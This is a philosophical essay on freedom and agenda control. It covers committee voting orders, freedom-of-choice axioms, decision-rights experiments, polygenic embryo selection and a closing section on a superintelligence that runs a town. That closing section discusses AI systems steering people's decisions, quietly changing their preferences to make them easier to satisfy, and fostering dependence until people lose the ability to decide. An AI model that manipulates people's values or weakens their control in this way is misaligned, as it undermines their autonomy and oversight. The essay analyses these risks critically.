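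Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried something like this on their large flying club, which was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) describes how they designed an agenda meant to lead the members to the fleet the two men wanted. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet.

The meeting alone couldn't show that the agenda had affected the outcome, since nobody could rerun it with the same members and a different voting order. So Levine and Plott ran laboratory experiments. They paid volunteers different amounts depending on which option their group adopted, so they knew how everyone ranked the options and could vary only the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision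 by controlling only its agenda. They add that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

People may not see through an agenda even when they can talk about it. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested groups in a setting designed to make discussion easier, and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. The laboratory results are better evidence than the club, which is a single case where the people who reported that the agenda worked had also designed it. But the club shows that someone can use an agenda to influence a real organisation whose members care about the result.

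### Giving the voters the agenda

The chair's power over the members would worry a republican even if she never used it. The obvious remedy is to let the members choose the agenda themselves, which would give them influence over the options they vote on.

Letting the members vote on the agenda doesn't solve the problem in the bus example. If they vote for what they prefer, A wins if it is held back, B wins if it is held back, and C wins if it is held back. Once the members understand this, they will rank the three agendas as they rank the proposals. A majority will prefer the first agenda to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Somebody then has to decide the order in which to vote on the agendas.

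They could draw the agenda by lot instead. Each result appears once in each column of the table, so each would have a one-in-three chance, whether or not the members looked ahead. A lottery would remove the chair's power without giving it to the members, so it would address the complaint about domination but not the wish for a say in what the options are.

They might do better to agree on an order for all future meetings before they know what the proposals will be. The order would still favour some proposals, but nobody could choose it to get a particular result.

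### Counting the options on a menu

A chair who draws up a shortlist decides how much choice voters have, as well as which result is likely. Economists have tried to measure the amount of choice by ranking menus, or "opportunity sets", according to the freedom they offer. In the lecture slides *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) explains that the formal theory takes the list of all possible options as given and so ignores negative freedoms. The theory therefore doesn't address who shortened the menu or by what right.

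Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking. With ways of leaving town as the options, they are:

1. *No choice is no choice.* Any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is as free as someone who can only take the blue bus.
2. *Two are better than one.* A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
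3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

Together, the axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options, though each axiom sounds harmless. By the first axiom, the train alone offers as much freedom as the blue bus alone. By the third, this equality holds when we add the red bus to both, so the red bus and the train offer as much freedom as the red bus and the blue bus. We can swap any option for another in this way, one at a time, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, adding a second option to a single one increases freedom, and the third extends this to longer menus. A longer menu therefore always offers more freedom than a shorter one, whatever options they contain.

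Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom "naive". It has the same weakness as ank's sum of freedoms, which would rise if bus tickets came in two colours. If the red bus and the blue bus differ only in colour, the second axiom fails, because people who have one gain almost nothing from the other. The third axiom also fails, because the red bus adds much more for someone who has only the train than for someone who has only the blue bus.

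One could try to fix the count by including only options whose removal would make a difference. If Ana can take the red bus or the train, both count. But if the town adds the blue bus, neither bus counts anymore, because Ana could lose either one and still have the other. The total falls from two to one, although she has lost nothing.

A better fix is to count *kinds* of option, so that the two buses count as one. Somebody then has to decide which differences make a new kind. Colour doesn't matter to Ana, but if the driver of the red bus refuses to carry Ben, the blue bus matters a great deal to him. We can't learn which differences matter from a list of vehicles, because that depends on what people want to do and what stands in their way.

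### What the options are worth

The economist Amartya Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu that we can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering how much people value what is on it. Three options that someone thinks are awful give her less freedom than three that she thinks are wonderful. He also rejected the first axiom. Ana has one option if she can leave town only by walking, and one if she can leave only by hopping on one leg. It is odd to say that she is equally free in both cases, since she would have chosen to walk anyway.

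Sen's reply deals with the buses, because Ana doesn't care about the colour and a second one adds nothing she values. But the reply could also lead to the view that a menu is worth only as much as the best thing on it. On that view, a chair who knows what Ana wants can delete everything else without making her any less free. A selector that left people a single history could then defend itself by saying that it had picked the one they liked best.

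Sen doesn't go that far. He points out that a starving person who eats nothing isn't fasting, because fasting means going without food that one could have had. An option can therefore matter even if nobody takes it. If Ana stays in town with Ben while the train is running, she turns down a chance to leave. If there is no train, she may be just as happy to be there, but she hasn't turned anything down for his sake.

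He also separates two aspects of freedom that a ranking of menus tends to merge. The *opportunity* aspect concerns what people can achieve, given what they value. The *process* aspect concerns how things come about, including whether people decide for themselves and whether others interfere. Suppose Ana has decided to spend Sunday at home. In the first case, she does. In the second, some men drag her out of the house, which harms both aspects. In the third, the men order her to stay at home and would stop her if she tried to leave. She spends Sunday as she had planned, but something is plainly wrong with the process. Whether she has also lost an opportunity depends on whether we describe the opportunity as staying at home, which she can still do, or as choosing to stay at home when she could go out, which she can't.

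The bus committee is harder to assess in these terms. The chair picks the agenda that suits her before the voting starts. A member who examined only the voting would miss this problem, because nobody interferes with a vote and all votes count equally. Comparing the members' opportunities wouldn't reveal it either, since every agenda gives one member their favourite and another their least favourite. The members can object that the chair decided which of them would get their favourite.

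### What people will give up to decide for themselves

If the process matters in its own right, people should sometimes accept a worse result to make a decision themselves. This is hard to test because people usually have other reasons to keep control. They may expect to decide better than anyone else would, or they may distrust whoever would decide for them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that separates the value of deciding from the value of its results.

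One of the games in it works as follows. Ana has the right to run a project and can hand it over to a stranger. If the project succeeds, she gets 220 points by running it her way or 190 if the stranger runs it his way. If it fails, she gets 100. Whoever runs the project also chooses its chance of success and pays for it, and a chance of *e*% costs *e*²/100 points. Ana's best choice is 60%, which costs 36 points, so on average she gets

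0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136.

If she hands the project over, the stranger pays the cost and she gets 100 + 90*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance of success. That equals 136 when *p* is 40%. Before she knows what the stranger has chosen, she has to name the lowest chance of success at which she would give up the decision. If she cares only about her average winnings, she will say 40%. If she says 65%, she keeps the decision even when handing it over would bring her almost 158.5 points instead of 136.

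Most people also care about risk, and some care about what the stranger gets, so the experimenters didn't rely on averages. In a second part, they turned each person's choices into two lotteries. One had the payoffs and chances she would have faced by keeping the decision, and the other had those she would have faced by giving it up at the lowest chance she accepted. Without being told where the lotteries came from, she stated the smallest certain payment she would take instead of each, under rules that made it costly to exaggerate. Neither lottery involved choosing who was in control, so anyone who cared only about results should have valued the two equally.

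People demanded extra before they would let somebody else decide. On average, the lottery they got by giving up the decision was worth 16.7% more to them than the one they got by keeping it.

The finding has held up well. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 people in Ana's role and got 17.0%. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) analysed 274 people in France and Japan and found average values between 13% and 25%, depending on the country and the version of the game. All of these participants were university students playing an abstract game for modest sums, so the percentages may not carry over to decisions about where to live or whom to marry.

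Ferreira and colleagues also asked *why* people want to decide. In one version, a computer program took the stranger's place, so there was no other person to depend on or have power over. In another, the program decided on behalf of a human who received the money. The effect did not shrink when a program took over, though it should have if people mainly disliked being subject to somebody else's decision. The only motive that clearly mattered in either country was a wish to carry out one's own decision, which the researchers call self-reliance.

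This counts against the view that people value choice chiefly because they don't want a master, though not decisively, because the stranger in the game has power over only one payment and gets it only on terms that Ana has set. Ferreira and colleagues also report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different experiment, did find that people valued independence from others. Both studies found that a desire for power over other people plays little part.

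Buffat and colleagues regard the effect as a possible source of bad decisions, because an organisation loses money when its managers refuse to delegate to somebody better placed. Sen could reply that people who pay to decide for themselves are getting something they want. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it measures only how much people give up, and whether they are wise to do so depends on whether deciding is valuable for its own sake.

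Buffat and colleagues also tested 30 pairs of people who had to agree on every choice, which is closer to the position of a committee. On average, the pairs valued the decision about as much as individuals did, at 17.6%. The figure was only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither partner reported feeling excluded or having given up, and 38.7% in the nine where at least one partner did. The published version of the study, *The intrinsic value of decision rights* (2023), calls this analysis exploratory, and nine pairs are too few to support much. Conflict may have made people value the decision more, or people who value it more may be more prone to conflict.

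## Parents who select which child will be born

Parents with several embryos and enough money for genetic testing can compare the predictions for each embryo and decide which to try to bring to term. Unlike a committee chair, they aren't choosing for people who already exist. They may be the closest thing in ordinary life to Molina's creator, though they know far less.

Suppose Clara's parents had five embryos, compared their scores and chose the one that became Clara. Nobody interferes with her now, and she acts for her own reasons. She may still wonder whether her parents' choice has left her less free than other people.

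### What the tests offered and what they could predict

Clinics have long tested embryos for disorders that a single gene causes, such as cystic fibrosis. Polygenic screening scores embryos for conditions and traits that depend on hundreds or thousands of genes. *Foretelling the Future* dates the first clinical use of such a score for type 1 diabetes to a 2019 report. As of May 2026, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the company Orchid calculated only health risks, Herasight also predicted height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics added eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. Screening could cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies said they had scored thousands of embryos and helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

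A polygenic score is a weighted count of the genetic variants that tend to go with a disease or trait. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, split an embryo's score into two parts:

score = average of the parents' scores + the embryo's own deviation from that average

A couple's embryos all share the same starting point, the average of the parents' genetic scores, so choosing among them can affect only the variation that comes from which genes each embryo inherits. That variation accounts for half of the variance in scores across the population, so a calculator that compares unrelated people exaggerates what parents can gain.

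In Klausner and colleagues' model, a person develops a disease if genetic and other risks together pass a threshold. The model also allows for embryos that fail to implant or miscarry, since the embryo with the lowest risk may never become a child. Earlier estimates ignored this and were too high. Three of the worked examples give these results, with the last column calculated from the drop in risk:

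| Couple | Disease | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Couples screened per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner has schizophrenia; four usable embryos on average | Schizophrenia | 7.95% | 6.43% | About 66 |
| One child already has the disease; both parents have high scores; five embryos | Type 1 diabetes | 4.45% | 2.24% | About 45 |
| No known family history; two possible births; parents avoid the top 10% of genetic risk | Coronary artery disease | 8.3% | 7.91% | About 256 |

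Klausner and colleagues call such results a "crude approximation" that holds only under the model's assumptions. Most of these diseases develop late in life, so nobody will be able to check the predictions against the children's health for decades. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by their breast cancer score with the usual choice by embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and it is unknown whether this would meaningfully affect a child's health.

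*Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside research, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence isn't part of reproductive medicine. It warns that relative risks can mislead parents. For example, if 0.34% of people get type 1 diabetes, a 35% reduction in relative risk lowers the absolute risk by only 0.12 percentage points.

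Claims about intelligence need even more care. In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a model that could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The company estimates that choosing the top embryo instead of an average one adds about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points.

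Even if the company's claims are right, including that the score accounts for 19% of the variance between siblings, the lowest-scoring embryo in a batch of ten would still turn out cleverer than the highest-scoring one about 15% of the time. If half of all transfers fail, and the company hasn't allowed for this, the gain from five embryos drops from about 5 points to about 3. An advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

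Clara's parents chose who would be born, but not which history she would live. They knew less than the selector who knows how people will probably respond to a letter, because a score doesn't predict what Clara would decide in any particular situation.

### Rights held in trust

Complaints about parents who decide too much often start from "The Child's Right to an Open Future", a 1980 essay by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. The essay uses "open future" in an ethical sense, which doesn't depend on whether statements about tomorrow are already true.

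Feinberg observed that adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be hit, while others, such as the right to practise a religion of one's choice, require a maturity that children lack. He argued that children still hold rights of the second kind as "rights in trust", which *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) describes as rights that children cannot exercise until they grow up. Somebody can violate such a right long before then. For example, a surgeon who sterilises a healthy baby takes away her right to decide whether to have children.

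Feinberg discussed Wisconsin v. Yoder, which *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) calls a test case of this right. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three Amish fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade because they thought high school encouraged competitiveness and worldly success, which their religion rejects. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Justice Douglas dissented in part. He objected that the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without finding out what most of the children wanted. One of them, he said, might have hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut.

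Feinberg thought the best argument against the parents was based on the interests of the adults their children would become. An education that prepares a girl only for life on an Amish farm makes most other lives very hard to reach, and she can't undo this by changing her mind at thirty. She can still choose among the lives that remain, but her parents ruled out the others before she was old enough to want them. Feinberg conceded that two more years of school might make little difference, so the case was closer than his principle suggests.

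### Whether an upbringing can keep everything open

Claudia Mills objected in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that no upbringing keeps the greatest number of options open, and that trying to keep them all open has a drawback of its own.

Suppose Clara has ten free hours a week as a child, and five careers, including violinist and gymnast, each require ten hours of practice a week from an early age. Her parents can keep one of these careers open by choosing the violin, but they keep none open if they give her two hours of each activity. A child who samples everything may also never find out what it is like to do one thing well. Similarly, Clara can't grow up both inside and outside a close religious community and then decide which childhood to have had.

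Mills's objection defeats the demand that parents give a child as many options as possible, but not the weaker demand that they leave the child a reasonable range of lives and not close off important ones without good reason. Violin lessons meet this weaker standard, but an education that prepares a child for only one way of life doesn't. Someone still has to judge which options are important, which can't be done by counting them.

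*No right to an open future* (2025) goes further, arguing that any justified claim of this kind rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights, and that talk of a right to an open future therefore only obscures what matters. This is plausible for Yoder, where we could just say that the children had an interest in more schooling.

Feinberg offered a way to judge how open a child's future is without counting options. Because an upbringing shapes the adult whose choices it is supposed to protect, he proposed that parents work with the child's natural tendencies when deciding which options to keep open. This is sensible advice for raising a child who already exists, but it can't guide a choice between embryos, because parents who select genes also select the tendencies. If genetic scores were much better than they are, parents who wanted a violinist could pick the embryo with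 the strongest inclination to music, then encourage that inclination as the child grew up. They would get the child they wanted while following Feinberg's advice exactly.

### Sharing the authorship of a life

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to such choices in *The Future of Human Nature* (English edition 2003). He contrasted them with upbringing, which a child can resist. If Clara's parents push her towards music, she can argue with them, give it up at sixteen or decide years later that they were right. She can't resist a decision about her genes in the same way, because it took effect before she existed.

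Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* explains that, in his view, a genetically enhanced person will see herself as partly somebody else's project and will share the authorship of her life with whoever chose her abilities. Habermas also thinks she can't see herself as the equal of the people who chose them, because they decided what she would be like and she could never have done the same to them. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since we can assume she would have consented to that, whereas a rational person might refuse an enhancement. According to *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024), he opposes selecting embryos for non-medical traits as well as enhancing them.

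An obvious reply is that nobody chooses her own genes. If Clara's parents had drawn lots for the embryo, she would have had no more say in her memory and height than she has now. Habermas can answer that a lottery has no plans for her, just as a storm that blocks the road has no plans for Ana, whereas Marcus might. This difference is real, but it concerns Clara's relationship with whoever chose her, not how much control she has over her life. The difference between the goddess Diana and a robot that implants the same zygote is of the same kind.

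The argument about authorship also fits gene editing better than selection. Nobody altered Clara's genes, just as a publisher who picks one manuscript out of five didn't write it.

If one-way decisions rule out equality, as the argument claims, then it seems no child could ever become her parents' equal. Clara's parents also decided whether to have a child, when to have her and which language she would learn first, and she could never have made those decisions for them. Habermas could say that only decisions about inborn traits rule out equality, but he would then need to explain why they matter so much more than the choice of a first language, which she can't undo either.

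Other critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine how a life goes. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that these critics misread him as making a point about empirical conditions and about means and ends. If the argument is instead about how Clara can understand herself, weak scores don't refute it, since parents can treat a child as a project even if the project fails. But then the parents' intentions matter, and parents who want to spare a child diabetes might pick the same embryo as parents who want a prize pupil.

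### A child who would not otherwise exist

Whatever her parents wanted, Clara can't easily say that she would have been better off if they had chosen differently. Derek Parfit named this difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Applied to her, it goes as follows:

1. If her parents had chosen another embryo, Clara would never have existed.
2. Her life is worth living.
3. So their choice wasn't worse for her than the alternative. (From 1 and 2.)
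4. An act harms a person only if it is worse for her than the alternative.
5. So their choice didn't harm Clara. (From 3 and 4.)

The same reasoning applies to freedom. If Clara tells her parents, "I would have been freer if you had chosen another embryo", she is wrong, because she would not have existed. The child from the other embryo might have had more options, but that child would have been someone else. Ernie, whom Mele's designer created for a purpose, is in the same position.

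The problem doesn't affect everything that parents do:

| What Clara's parents do | Would she have existed otherwise? | Can she say that she would have been freer? |
|---|---|---|
| Take her out of school at fourteen | Yes | Yes, if this closed off lives she could have led |
| Edit a gene in the embryo that becomes her | Yes, if a small change leaves her the same person | Yes, if the edit cost her options |
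| Choose her embryo out of five | No | No |

*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* reports considerable dispute about how genetic interventions might threaten the right to an open future. The table suggests that the dispute arises partly because Feinberg's right protects a particular child from losing options, and selection takes no options away from the child who is born.

Parfit thought that choices about who will exist can be mistaken. He imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby at once and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with a better start. Most people think she had a reason to wait, even though not waiting didn't make her actual child worse off. Parfit explained this by comparing outcomes instead of what happens to any one person. If the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those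 who exist have worse lives than the people who would have existed instead would have had.

By this standard, parents have a reason to choose the child with the best prospects, which may include having more options. That supports screening if it works. The standard gives Clara no grounds for complaint, since she is presumably the child her parents had reason to choose.

### Complaints that do not depend on harm

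People can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward described an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him.

In 1982, Gregory Kavka described a case closer to Clara's. A rich man pays a couple, who would otherwise have had no child, to conceive one and hand the child over to him as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and he would not exist without the contract. Those facts seem a very poor answer to his complaint that the couple made him a slave, and they would be no better an answer if his owner were as kind as Marcus.

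But both victims could have lived a life in which people respected their rights. The airline could have sold the man a ticket, and the couple could have refused to hand over the child once he was born. A selected child who objects to the genes she was selected for has no such alternative.

Dena Davis developed Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (Davis 1997), she used Yoder to think about subjects far from religion and schools. In another essay that year, she argued that parents who deliberately have a deaf child violate this right. If they do it by choosing an embryo, the hearing child they could have had would have been someone else. Davis's conclusion can still stand if it is wrong to create a person knowing that nobody will be able to satisfy her rights. This principle is coherent and doesn't require comparing her life with another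 she might have led. But it condemns the choice only if a deaf person's options fall below what the right guarantees, and many deaf people would deny that theirs do.

This principle doesn't help Clara, because her parents' choice closed off no important way of life. They chose an embryo with a slightly lower risk of disease and perhaps a few more IQ points. *No right to an open future* recommends appealing to her interests, but that doesn't help her either, because no other choice of embryo would have served her interests better.

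She could instead object to her parents' reasons. If they wanted a clever child to show off to their friends, she can fairly say that they treated her as a means to their own ends, without claiming to be worse off. But parents who conceive a child in the ordinary way can have the same motives.

A selected child's strongest complaint may be about what her parents do after she is born. The bioethicist James Tabery told NPR that he could imagine a parent saying, "We paid for you to be smart." ASRM warns that parents might encourage or restrict a child's opportunities because of her scores, even against her wishes. Ishii (2026) points out in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that children may not meet such expectations, partly because they make their own decisions.

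The non-identity problem doesn't apply to this complaint. If Clara's parents push her towards mathematics and refuse to pay for music lessons, she already exists, and she would have had more options if they had ignored the scores. They would also be limiting her options on poor evidence, since even by Nucleus's figures its score leaves about four fifths of the variance in intelligence between siblings unexplained.

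## A superintelligence that runs the world and leaves people room to decide

Clara's parents could push her towards mathematics, but they couldn't predict how she would respond, and she could leave home at eighteen. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, might predict her very well and stay in her life permanently. Suppose one runs the whole town. It operates the buses, assigns jobs and prevents accidents, but lets the residents decide where to live, how to spend their days and whom to marry.

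### The comparison with physics

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, compares a superintelligence that runs the world to the laws of physics. Ana's arm moves only as those laws allow, so physics already carries out everything she does, but compatibilists don't conclude that physics decides for her. According to the post, a superintelligence may likewise know what Ana will decide, influence her actions or even carry them out without telling her, and none of this by itself takes away her influence over them.

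The author's earlier post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024), uses the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. A good compiler may rearrange the instructions beyond recognition, but the machine's behaviour still depends on what the programmer wrote. In the same way, if the system works out that Ana will want to stay in town and renews her lease before she asks, its action still depends on what she would decide. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another 2025 post, adds that a superintelligence could have non-coercion as one of its aims.

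Several readers of the 2024 post objected that the system can choose the circumstances in which Ana decides. One compared this to a cook boiling water, who plainly controls whether the water boils even though she doesn't direct the individual processes inside the kettle. Another said that if such steering never fails, Ana's decisions are still the immediate cause of what she does, but they serve somebody else's goals. A related discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, gives an extreme example in which a system arranges a person's surroundings so that he sips his water at 10:04:22 instead of three seconds later, because that is very slightly better. The writer calls this a total loss of human control, though not necessarily of human agency.

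These objections depend on the fact that a superintelligence can have aims, while physics has none. Suppose Ana stays in town because of her friends. The difference shows up when we ask what she would have done if she had cared less about them:

| What Ana lives under | What she does | If she had cared less about her friends |
|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | Stays | She would have left |
| A system that works out her decision and carries it out | Stays | She would have left |
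| A system that aims to keep her in town | Stays | She would have stayed, because it would have found another inducement |

The comparison with physics holds for a system that only carries out Ana's decisions, but not for one that offsets any change in her, because then the outcome no longer depends on what she values. Ana's actual life could be the same in all three cases, so she might not be able to tell which one she was in.

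The author replies that under strong manipulation Ana is no longer there to make decisions, so they don't become somebody else's. One reader asked whether this also applies to someone who repeats whatever a cult leader tells her, since she could stop obeying tomorrow and be herself again. The question is a good one because the author's reply makes the original claim true almost by definition. If anything that takes away Ana's decisions counts as removing Ana, her decisions remain hers whatever the system does, but this doesn't protect her. The author accepts that the idea does little to keep anyone present, and offers it as a way to state what we should want from a superintelligence.

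In another case from the 2024 post, the system shows Ana a formal proof of what she will do. She can ignore it and do something else, as Ben does with announcements, in which case the proof was never correct. A reader answered that the system could search for a proof that would remain correct after she read it, much as the pollster looked for a forecast that allowed for the voters' reactions. If Ana defies every proof, no such proof exists, but the system can still steer her without showing her one.

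### What Ana would decide in other lives

The 2025 post proposes a test for whether a decision is really Ana's. It starts from the fact that a program's code determines what the program does with every possible input. The life Ana actually leads depends partly on whom she meets and what happens to her, but the set of all lives she could lead, under every possible influence, depends only on her.

The test has four steps:

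1. Take all of these hypothetical lives.
2. Discard those in which something rewrites Ana's brain or overpowers her judgement. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence and no brilliant swindlers. In others, her thinking gradually improves in harmless ways.
3. Look at what she decides in the lives that remain, and combine the results.
4. Let Ana, from within those lives, settle most of the questions about which lives count and how to combine them.

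The last step should lead to what the author calls "some sort of fixpoint", which we can picture as a set of lives in which Ana approves of using that set. A superintelligence can't influence the result without spoiling it, and it can't help her reach it unless she asks for help within those lives. The author concludes that human decisions are still necessary, because a process that doesn't depend on how Ana decides isn't following her decisions.

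This is better than asking Ana what she wants after she has spent years with a system that can talk her into anything, but somebody still has to choose which histories to include. Suppose only eight are left to consider. In four of them, an old friend visits and describes life in the city, and Ana leaves every time. In the four without a visit, she leaves once. She leaves in five of the eight, so if the majority decides, the test's result is that she would leave. If the friend's visit counts as overpowering, the four histories with a visit are excluded. Ana leaves in one of the remaining four, so the result is that she would stay.

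We could let Ana decide whether the friend's influence was fair. Suppose she thinks it was fair in exactly the five lives in which she leaves. If we start with all eight lives, in five of them she approves of including the visits. If we start with the four that have no visit, in three of them she disapproves. Either way, the majority favors the set we started with, so whoever picks that set determines what Ana "would" decide. The forecaster who could truthfully announce any of three attendance levels had the same kind of power.

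The test is more useful when the influence is extreme. If Ana stays in nearly every life without a superintelligence and leaves only in lives where a superintelligence has spent a year persuading her, we have good reason to doubt that leaving is her decision.

If the actual Ana decides to leave but the collection implies she would stay, a system that follows the collection will overrule her in her own name. The author goes further and allows that people might keep their influence while existing only in worlds that a superintelligence imagines. That may preserve something of Ana's, but few people would call it being left room to decide. The author concedes that it may be too much for most readers.

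### Decisions that are one's own but change little

Even if all Ana's decisions are her own, she may find that little depends on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this complaint in "Amputation of Destiny" (2008) about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably among superintelligent Minds that do almost everything important. Yudkowsky thought this made the human characters hangers-on in their own story. He suggested keeping superintelligences out of the areas where people compete, or creating people who wouldn't mind being overshadowed.

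*Free to Optimize* (2009) starts from the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. Later judges may know more than earlier ones, but when courts keep to precedent, people can predict how they will rule and plan around it. For a similar reason, the essay favors a world with better rules over one with a god who answers prayers. Ana can plan her move if everyone who gives a month's notice gets a seat on the bus, but not if the system decides each morning who would benefit most from leaving.

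According to a comment under *Free to Optimize*, we can predict judges because we think much as they do. A world where gods cleverer than us keep meddling would be harder to predict. The comment also proposes that the law be short enough for one person to read all of it in a month.

Known rules protect people's plans, but a superintelligence could still use those rules to select a future. If it could foresee what the residents would do under each set of rules, it could pick the set that led to the history it wanted, as Molina's creator picked circumstances. Ana's plans would succeed, but she would be living in a future that the superintelligence had picked.

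The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would be left for people to do if technology could do everything better. If they only lost their jobs, they could still garden, exercise and bring up their children. But machines might also grow better gardens, keep people fit without exercise and bring up children better, so no one's effort would be needed for practical reasons. Bostrom thinks people could still adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops the ball in doesn't help achieve it.

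Both LessWrong posts are partly responses to this worry. They argue that nobody else, however capable, can take over Ana's deciding, because a decision somebody else made wouldn't be hers. This is true, but it applies equally to choosing between tea and coffee and to choosing whom to marry. The argument shows that only Ana can make her own decisions, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that they might no longer be necessary to anything else.

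### Losing the ability to decide

A reader of the 2025 post raised the more practical problem that people who defer to an AI may never develop the skills their freedom depends on, such as controlling short-term urges. The author replied that the post was about a different question, whether people must become unnecessary to arranging their own influence. But the reader's problem still affects the test of hypothetical lives, because that test shows what a capable Ana would decide, and the actual Ana may no longer be capable.

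*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) centres on this problem. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and eventually puts everyone under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't. Each person can either make her own decisions and get worse results, or submit to the AI. As people submit more often, they lose their ability to think critically and make decisions.

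Krook assumes that nothing could compensate for a loss of autonomy, but most people don't behave as if they believed this. In the experiments on decision rights, people wanted about 17% extra before they would let someone else decide. Suppose Ana wants the same premium before she lets the system decide for her. Her own choices are worth 100 to her on average and the system's are worth 115, so she keeps deciding for herself. When the system's choices improve to 120, she hands over. After some years without practice, her own choices are worth only 80. If the system's choices then fell back to 115, they would still be worth about 44% more than hers, and she wouldn't take the decisions back. Each of her steps is reasonable given her preferences, but together they leave her dependent on the system.

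The numbers are invented, and Ana could avoid the result by practising. Krook's forecast also assumes that the system offers people ready-made decisions rather than teaching. A good teacher knows more than her pupils and leaves them better at deciding, so a gap in ability doesn't by itself make people lose their skills. Whether they do depends on whether the system aims to get better results or to make people better at deciding.

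### When an AI does what people want

AI researchers often try to build systems that do what people want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argued that this isn't enough to keep people in control, because a system that has to satisfy people can make its task easier by changing what they want, for instance by making their goals simpler and more predictable.

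They define agency as a forward-looking ability to select goals that promote one's well-being. It requires several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve them. They call having several goals available "non-domination", but Pettit uses that word differently. The Ana whom Marcus owned may have had many valuable goals to choose from, but only as long as he allowed it.

Mitelut and colleagues measure a person's agency by giving each of her goals a value, which reflects both how much it would contribute to her well-being and whether she can achieve it, and adding up the values:

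*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

Suppose Ana values staying with her friends at 4, taking a job in the city at 3 and studying abroad at 3, for a total of 10. The system recommends something that raises the value of staying to 11 and makes the other two impossible. Her total rises to 11, even though she has only one option left.

Mitelut and colleagues see that a plain sum can hide losses like this, so if a goal's value falls, they multiply its new value by a penalty factor, ζ. This doesn't help Ana, because a goal she can no longer achieve is presumably worth 0, and 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. Her total is still 11. The penalty affects goals that an action damages but not those it destroys. Subtracting the amount lost would work better. Ana has lost goals worth 6, so subtracting this from 11 gives 5, well below the 10 she started with.

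The paper mainly proposes that AI systems should evaluate their effect on human agency separately from how well they satisfy people's wishes, and that no economic gain should automatically outweigh a loss of agency. This proposal doesn't depend on the formula. Since nobody could calculate the effects of every action on everyone, the paper suggests starting with a check against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

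Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. In one simulation, the value she placed on each option drifted at random over 10,000 steps, and she kept choosing all four about equally often. They then added an AI that recommended the option it predicted she would value most and slightly raised the value she placed on it. This effect was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but she came to choose a single option almost all the time.

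A rough calculation shows why such a small nudge can matter. If a value moves up or down by 1 at random 10,000 times, it typically ends up about 100 away from where it began, because most of the moves cancel out. A steady push of 0.005 per move in one direction adds up to 50. After 40,000 moves, the typical random distance and the total push are both about 200. In the simulation, the nudge also reinforces itself, because raising an option's value makes the AI more likely to recommend it again.

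The loss was smaller when the AI knew only the person's original values and couldn't update them, but it still happened. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the options much better.

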